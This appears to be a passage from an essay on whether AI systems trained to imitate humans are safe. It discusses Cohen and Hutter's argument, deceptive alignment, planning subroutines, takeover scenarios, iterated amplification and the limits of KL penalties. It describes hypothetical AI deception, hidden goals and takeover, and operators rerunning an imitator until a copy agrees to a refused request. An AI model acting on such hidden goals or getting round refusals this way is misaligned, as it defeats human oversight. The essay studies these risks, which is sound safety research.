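The evidence better supports a more modest use, which is using a good predictor to estimate roughly how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, and so how much a theory leaves unexplained. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on data from an experiment in which people chose between two products using experts' ratings. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a theory that people count the good ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this theory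 did not, and found that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. After they changed the theory to weigh both considerations together, it fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that "prediction in this context is a red herring", because nobody had used a theory of cognition to build Centaur. In the ratings experiment, though, the prediction led to a theory that a person can read and test. Oh and Gobet also recommend using the model this way, but only for the kinds of experiment in its training data. For a new kind, the psychologist would first have to recruit some people to check whether the model resembles them.

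## Whether an imitator of humans stays within what humans do

Some AI researchers hope that imitators will be safer than other advanced AI systems, because a system that acts as a person would should be about as dangerous as a person. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would be easy to distinguish from a human, but training pushes imitators towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe has to show that every step of the story is plausible.

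The argument is only about extinction, so it does not rule out fraud, cruelty or anything else that people do. It also depends on the imitator behaving like a person in new situations. Centaur does not always do this. For example, it recalls 256 digits perfectly.

### Unwilling or unable

Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the paper in a forum post also titled *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Matthew Barnett replied that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, which doesn't show that nobody would if they could. If he is right, history contains no evidence about what people would do with that much power, and an imitator with more than human abilities might do things that some people have wanted to do but couldn't.

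Grilo answered that extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, so hardly anyone with $10 million would take large risks to reach $10 trillion. A good imitator would share this attitude and gain power gradually, as people do. Barnett thought that at least a tenth of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent from others, if they could get it and spend it.

Barnett's objection weakens the part of the argument about control more than the part about extinction, since he also expects that most people wouldn't want humanity to die out. He points out, though, that this is a guess about a situation nobody has been in. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people do want humanity to die out, so the safety of an imitator depends on whom it imitates.

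Barnett still agrees that imitators are probably safe, because he thinks imitation is unlikely to give them such enormous powers. But he doubts that relying on an AI system's weakness is a sound long-term strategy.

### Goals inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause extinction. Four of them depend on what the imitator computes internally, because they involve something with its own goals, inside the imitator or one of its models of the world, taking over the imitator's output.

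The Attention Director Argument comes from a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Predicting people well requires choices about what to think about next, and whatever makes these choices has the goal of an accurate prediction. It might try to control the world to achieve that goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would need a model of what its choices do. So far, its choices have affected only the computation it is part of, so the simplest model that fits its experience covers only that computation, up to the point where it outputs the prediction. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world would be more complicated and no more accurate.

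In Paul Christiano's Cartesian Demon Argument, a predictor considers the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data it receives. If it gives this hypothesis enough weight, it may copy a deliberate "mistake" that they insert at a critical moment to serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from a range of worlds worth influencing. The predictor could explain the same data by picking from that range directly, which is simpler because it leaves out the beings.

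Cohen and Hutter adapt the Deceptive Alignment Argument from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about learned goals. In this argument, a process inside a neural network predicts people well during training only so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter see no reason why such a process would believe that the world lasts beyond the next adjustment to the network. While it waits, it only approves the output of whatever part of the network imitates people, which they consider a trivial task. Training should therefore replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They don't consider this objection conclusive, because it depends on how developers design the network.

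Of these arguments, the Rational Subroutine Argument is the closest to the subject of executing algorithms. Means-end reasoning is working out which actions would achieve a goal. Yudkowsky remarked in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person doing means-end reasoning must have that ability somewhere inside it. The worry is that the part with this ability will conclude that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends.

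Cohen and Hutter reply by distinguishing two kinds of planning. People plan fairly well and a bit lazily, and predicting them requires only planning of that kind. The other kind of planner would use every resource it could possibly reach, and nobody has shown that simulating one would help to predict people.

They also point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator is predicting someone who wants to have computers manufactured and who can send emails and use a bank account. The routine works out which emails and payments would achieve this and stores the answer in memory, but nothing sends the emails or makes the payments, so no computers are made. The routine could affect the world directly only if the imitator used it to work out which values to write into that memory to achieve some effect. Predicting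 a person doesn't require this, because the person doesn't act by writing to the imitator's memory.

This is a good answer to the idea that an ability to plan will start acting by itself. But an imitator's final output often leaves the computer. If developers connect an imitation of an office worker to her email account, the emails it writes are sent. The imitator's safety then depends on the claim that its plans are ordinary human plans.

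### Working towards someone else's aim

People also produce plans that are not their own. Someone who hates chess can work out the moves of a chess program on paper, and the moves will be as good as the program. This suggests an objection to the whole idea that imitation limits what a system does:

1. With enough paper and time, people can follow instructions for any procedure.
2. A faithful imitator that receives the same instructions will follow them too.
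3. Some procedures choose actions that serve an aim, whether or not the person following them shares it.
4. A faithful imitator can therefore produce the choices of a system with aims that no human has.

If this is right, saying that an imitator "only does what a human would do" rules out very little. The distinction between human and optimal planning doesn't answer the objection, because a person who never plans optimally on her own can still follow someone else's written instructions for an exhaustive search.

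Suppose a company wants as many customers as possible to renew their subscriptions. It gives a clerk a worksheet with ten possible messages for each week and a formula that predicts how many customers will renew after any sequence of messages. She has to score every sequence and write down the best. The worksheet is an optimiser, a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest, and she doesn't need to care about subscriptions to run it. If each sequence takes 20 small steps, the work grows like this:

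| Weeks planned | Sequences | Steps | One clerk, one step per second | 1,000 imitators, ten steps per second each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5.6 hours | 2 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2 million | 69 working days | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 10 million | 200 million | 28 working years | 5.6 hours |
| 8 | 100 million | 2 billion | 278 working years | 2.3 days |

The speeds are invented, and the table does not include checking. If the formula predicts that frightened customers renew, the best sequence may include a false warning that their accounts are about to close.

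### Refusing, tiring and running out of time

A defender of imitation can reply that a real clerk would see the false warning and object, and that a faithful imitator would object just as often. But if the worksheet gave the messages as the digits 0 to 9, the clerk would write down "3, 3, 7" without knowing what it meant. Gertrude Blanch's clerks worked on wartime calculations in much the same way.

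Even when the messages are readable, an operator can keep asking. If nine people in ten would refuse a request, a faithful imitator refuses it nine times in ten, and an operator who runs it 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one copy that agrees. A manager could ask 22 people too, but they might complain to each other or call a journalist, whereas the copies wouldn't remember the earlier requests.

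People also get tired and give up, and an exact imitation would too. But a clerk with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up at each step has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 steps. An operator can have each copy of the imitation do 100 steps and then leave a note for a fresh copy, as Turing's clerk does for herself. If a copy gives up partway, the operator can repeat that stretch.

A person can complete only a small number of steps, but an imitator can complete far more because a company can copy it, speed it up and run it through the night. The two billion steps that would take seven clerks their entire careers take the thousand imitators a weekend. The imitators would need to vote on their steps to catch mistakes, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, but copies of one model may share more mistakes than different people do.

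Long runs of this kind are rare in human records, and it is harder to say what follows from that. The imitator may be bad at them. Or it may have learned to follow rules from textbooks and computer programs without seeing enough cases in which a person stopped and asked what the work was for. Either way, its behaviour on long runs depends on how it generalises, which records of people don't determine.

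The best reply to the objection is that anyone with the company's worksheet could program an ordinary computer to follow it, and the computer would finish the two billion steps in about a second. Getting an imitator to do it by hand wouldn't let the company do anything new. To be dangerous on the scale that Cohen and Hutter discuss, the procedure would also need a formula that predicted how the whole world would respond to its actions, and nobody knows how to write one. Cohen and Hutter give a similar reply to the Character Destiny Argument, inspired by Gwern Branwen's fiction, in which an imitator comes to treat its own text as a story about an AI taking over the world. A human author can write that story, but can't include a plan that would work.

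So the objection shows that a long series of small actions can be unsafe even if each one is safe. This matters little if people use an imitator for one email at a time, but a great deal if they build a larger system out of thousands of copies. The objection doesn't show, however, that an imitator would cause a catastrophe.

### A tree of short tasks

Christiano has proposed building such a system by iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones, which she passes to AI assistants. Developers train a new model to imitate the person and her assistants working together, and this model becomes the assistant in the next round. After many rounds, the model should approximate an enormous tree of people, in which each person does a short piece of work and can pass parts of it to others. The idealised tree is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

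If everyone in the tree asks ten questions, the sixth layer below the top has a million people. At ten minutes each, they do about 83 years of full-time work in total, but an imitator never has to copy more than ten minutes of it at a time.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether a large enough team of this kind could carry out any reasoning at all, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. He wants the team to know whatever a program's calculations imply, which requires more than being universal in Turing's sense. For example, if a program simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, a team with paper could update all the atoms correctly without knowing what Alice had just said.

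He calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any computation that is simple enough compared with it. To find out what the team believes, one asks it. To find out what a computation believes, he allows any reasonable method, such as assuming that a chess program is trying to win and inferring from its moves which positions it rates highly. The team is better informed, from our point of view, if we would side with the team after learning what both believe. In symbols,

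𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴀ[X] | Φ],

where X is any quantity within fixed limits, 𝔼 is our expectation, 𝔼ᴀ is the team's, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. If the team expects a bridge to hold 70 tonnes and the program's behaviour implies 40, we should expect about 70.

The team can grow with the computation, but Christiano hopes it would need to be only slightly more powerful than the computation, just as a universal machine can run any other with a modest slowdown. Such a team could supervise a system it didn't design. If the system proposed a computer with a working backdoor, the team would know about the backdoor. *Towards formalizing universality* presents the definition as preliminary, and Christiano doubts that any of the practical versions he lists would meet it without further ideas.

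He also doesn't expect the tree to be universal if its members may receive any input, because complicated enough inputs are likely to make people behave badly. For example, a long, clever message might deceive someone. He would restrict each person to inputs small enough that she responds reasonably to all of them.

Christiano acknowledges that this protects each person more than it protects the team. Nobody could corrupt a clerk by showing her one of six symbols, but clerks who each apply one of the 22 rules of a small universal machine can together run any program, including a harmful one. A commenter similarly argued that one version of the scheme may be open to attack even if none of the people in it are, because it is Turing complete. One stored item can hold the contents of a tape, and another can hold the machine's position on it.

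### A person or a hand-coded algorithm

In an online discussion, a critic asked Christiano what the people in such a tree would still contribute. The system has to understand its users and notice when a request is ambiguous. Another participant had suggested that AI researchers could train the overseer, the person whose work the system copies, to do this. The critic couldn't think of any training that would let someone do this by working with small inputs, unless it amounted to "execute this hand-coded algorithm". In that case, the developers could give the algorithm to a computer instead of a person.

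Christiano replied that even with rather small inputs, people can express far more than a hand-coded program can. But he also saw about a 50 per cent chance, assuming that amplification works at all, that researchers would find an algorithm that works but is extremely slow. Amplification could then approximate it quickly. He agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped for one that would become better at such things as the tree grew, without ever starting to work against its users. The critic wondered how anyone could find out whether this was possible before building the system, and Christiano suggested experiments in which people break complex tasks into simple pieces.

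Much depends on how small the person's input is. If she sees one of four states and one of six symbols, there are 24 possible inputs. Developers can check her response to every one, but she is only following a rule table, and the critic is right that her humanity adds nothing. If she can read 200 characters drawn from an alphabet of 100, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Her answers can then draw on everything she has learned, which is what Christiano wants from her, but nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of those answers.

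The assurance that an imitator does only what a human would do is therefore most informative when inputs are large, which is also when it is hardest to verify. With very small inputs it is easy to verify, but we can't infer from it what the whole tree will do, because that depends on whoever wrote the rules.

### Planning almost like a person

All of this assumes that the imitation is exact. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) concerns an imitator that is slightly wrong. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something like their planning process. It probably won't learn exactly the right process, and a planner that differs from a human one might be dangerous. For example, a model trained to imitate someone who thinks only a certain distance ahead might learn to plan without any limit. Krueger says that such mistakes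 could be harmless and that he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

Cohen and Hutter turn this into their Simplicity of Optimality Argument, in which "achieve this in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so the imitator learns the simpler one. They answer that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish the two. No human has ever ensured a plan's success by first taking over the world, and the imitator has to account for all the data, not just the cases where people did unusually well.

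Small differences between two models' predictions add up over many choices. Suppose a model of limited planning gives each recorded choice a probability of 0.6, and a model of unlimited planning gives it 0.5. After 100 choices, the evidence favours limited planning by 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million to one. The evidence can't distinguish the models if they make the same predictions in every recorded case and differ only in unrecorded situations.

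Krueger called a similar reply a very good argument in a discussion of his post. But he was thinking of neural networks, which may learn a general idea first and its exceptions later. A network might learn to plan before it learns how limited human planning is, and be dangerous until then. This gives developers a reason not to let a half-trained imitator act, but it doesn't show that a fully trained one would plan without limit.

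Cohen and Hutter's reassurance also applies only to imitators. They think systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term could well cause extinction, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds differently. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as a mixture of the two. Developers start with a text predictor and then train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, while penalising it for moving too far from the original predictor's probabilities.

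Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard if the predictor is a Bayesian imitator, which weighs many possible models of a person, as Solomonoff's mixture does. In an unfamiliar situation, its predictions of what the person would do are uncertain. If it gives some harmful action a probability of one in 1,000, a model that always takes the action there incurs a penalty of only about ten bits, which a large enough reward will outweigh. Cohen and colleagues would prefer a stricter rule based on the imitator that asks its demonstrator for help, though no computer can yet run that method in full.
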